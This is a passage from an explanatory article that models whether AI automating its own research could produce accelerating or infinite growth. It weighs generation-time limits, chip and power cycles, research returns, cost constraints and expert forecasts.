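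Politics can interrupt this loop more easily than the software loop. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth of projects over three years, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite. Spending on AI could also outgrow what the economy can support, since no company can keep tripling its budget every year.

### Could growth become infinite?

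Some models of an intelligence explosion predict that capability will reach infinity on a particular date. Few if any researchers take this literally, but it affects how sudden they expect the change to be. Ord shows that this prediction depends on assuming that each cycle of the feedback loop can become arbitrarily short, which many of the models leave implicit.

He proves that capability reaches infinity by a finite date only if the generation times of an endless series of trips add up to a finite total and the gains from those trips add up to more than any limit. A huge gain on each trip can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the trips take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, a thousand of them take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. The total keeps growing without limit, so the AI can't complete infinitely many trips by any date.

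In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which infinitely many doublings of computing speed take a finite amount of time. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and AI does all the research behind it. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

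The table also shows what happens if no doubling can take less than six months, perhaps because someone has to make and install the new chips.

| Doubling | Time taken without a minimum | Years since the start | Time taken with a six-month minimum | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| Second | 1 year | 3 | 1 year | 3 |
| Third | 6 months | 3.5 | 6 months | 3.5 |
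| Fourth | 3 months | 3.75 | 6 months | 4 |
| Fifth | 6.5 weeks | 3.88 | 6 months | 4.5 |
| Tenth | 34 hours | 3.996 | 6 months | 7 |
| Twentieth | 2 minutes | Just under 4 | 6 months | 12 |

Without the minimum, the AI would have to design, make and install a new generation of computers in two minutes. With it, computers are 16 times as fast after four years, and their speed then quadruples every year, compared with 1.4-fold growth a year at the start. They are about a million times as fast after 12 years, but their speed never becomes infinite.

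Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might follow a similar path. Growth would speed up while AI shortens each improvement cycle, settle at a fast but steady rate once the cycles can't get any shorter, and level off as the AI approaches some limit. An AI can already rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but Ord expects gains of that kind to run out quickly unless something also improves the model.

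Burtsev's model has a similar limit. If each improvement takes six months to lead to another twice as large, the improvements can at most double in size every six months, however many researchers the laboratory adds. Halving the delay would allow them to double every three months.

Whether growth is accelerating also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The Epoch index resembles a chess rating, since Cunningham and colleagues convert a steady rise in points into exponential growth in capability. METR's finding that scores are rising twice as fast as before is therefore a meaningful comparison with the past, but it doesn't show that intelligence in some absolute sense is doubling faster.

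Some measures of AI progress could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. A model that never failed at the type of task METR uses, however long the task, would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at work that the tasks don't test.

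### The chip and energy loops

Solomonoff's example is about computer hardware, where a minimum generation time is hardest to avoid. A full cycle takes about 37 months for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, or 16 months on an optimistic schedule, and a power project can take five years.

A slow loop has to achieve much more per cycle than a fast one to keep up. Suppose each three-month software loop raises effective compute by 20%.

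| Loop | Length of one trip | Gain per trip that matches the software loop |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 3 months | 1.2 times |
| Chips, on the optimistic schedule | 16 months | 2.6 times |
| Chips, at Jalapeño's pace | 37 months | 9.5 times |
| Power project | 5 years | 38 times |

A 2.6-fold gain from a new chip is conceivable, but at that pace the AI would use up the 200-fold improvement that Epoch allows for present chip technology in about seven years. One site could not realistically increase its power 38-fold with each project, and one such increase across all the world's data centres would take almost two-thirds of the electricity the world now uses.

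An AI could still benefit from running all the loops at once. A new chip or power station multiplies the gains from software. It also lets a laboratory run more experiments, which would help if ideas that need few experiments are becoming scarce. The slower loops could therefore make a fading software loop speed up again.

Energy supply might also grow much faster than it does today if robots built the power stations. But in Binder's model of an automated economy, the doubling time of physical output falls to about a year and stays there. In Ord's terms, that is fast exponential growth. Output would grow much faster than it does now, but the growth rate would stop rising.

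### How far apart are the two sides?

Researchers at Forethought have made the most detailed case that software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson find that past returns to software research are too low for progress to accelerate with a fixed human staff, but they expect this to change once AI can do all the research. In 2025, Davidson and Houlden guessed that such a process had a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance of producing more than ten years of progress in that time.

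Their case depends heavily on the return to research, for which they start from Epoch's figure of 1.4 for computer vision. If doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort, the loop has a strength of 1.4 and progress accelerates. If experiments make up half of the effort and the number of chips is fixed, the strength falls to 0.7 and progress slows. Labour would have to account for at least 71% of research effort for the loop to sustain itself, or all of it if the return is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Cleverer AI could lower both thresholds, for example by choosing better experiments, but little is known about how far thinking can replace compute, as Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results show.

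The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues implies that the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam thinks it is much further away. He wrote in September that it would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger", which implies that it now has about 0.1 to 0.2 of the strength it needs.

METR's later findings are hard to reconcile with Naam's figure. With steady growth in people and chips, a loop with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would eventually make algorithmic progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's estimates imply that AI's added help makes Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Naam could still be right if the speed-up is a temporary result of adopting AI, or if it is confined to tasks that are easy to score. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

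Cunningham and colleagues think an AI could become steadily better at finding more efficient algorithms without becoming much better at work that is hard to check. The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, so it would keep running while most of the economy changed little. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near future than a broad one. But a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything else.

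The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas emphasise rising costs, which could stop the process even if each model were good enough to help build a better one. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $10 billion, and each successor costs three times as much and earns twice as much. The fifth successor costs $243 billion and earns $320 billion. The sixth costs $729 billion and earns $640 billion, so a company that had to cover its costs would not build it. AI that made development cheaper would postpone that point, and if costs grew no faster than revenue, the point would never arrive.

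Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, uses the term "lossy self-improvement". Burtsev's model can quantify such losses because it includes the share of AI's potential help that survives testing, review and integration into the next model. Suppose that each improvement would lead to another 1.6 times as large if nothing were lost. The process fades if only half of the benefit survives, because each improvement is then 0.8 times as large as the last, but it grows if 70% survives, because the ratio is then 1.12. A laboratory could therefore move from fading to growing improvement by getting better at checking and using its AI's work, even if the AI was no more capable.

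A loop that crosses the threshold can fall back below it. In Burtsev's main example, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the present approach to AI. He places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, purely for illustration. Research is twice as hard as today when capability reaches 0.5, and five times as hard at 0.8. If AI's help starts at 2.5 times what the loop needs and stays the same, the loop amplifies improvements until capability reaches 0.6. Progress is therefore still accelerating when AI passes human level, but it begins to fade before AI reaches superintelligence. A new approach to AI could raise the limit and start the process again.

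Burtsev adds that an industry can cross the threshold before any single company does. Suppose there are two similar laboratories, and an improvement at either one leads to another 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and one 0.4 times as large at its rival. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but together they could, because each improvement leads to further improvements totalling 1.1 times its size. This gives some support to McCandlish's argument that publishing the details of Anthropic's speed-up would help others go faster.

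Forecasts have shifted since August 2025, when the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 8%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He also warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, because small differences in acceleration can change the date a great deal.

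Better measurements would narrow these differences, but perhaps not enough. Loops with strengths of 0.9 and 1.1 would look similar for some time, and present estimates are far from accurate enough to tell them apart. Ord says that even a reliable measurement above 1 would describe only the present, since the strength can change as AI improves. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, because a fall from three months to three weeks would give a warning that might appear only later in benchmark scores.
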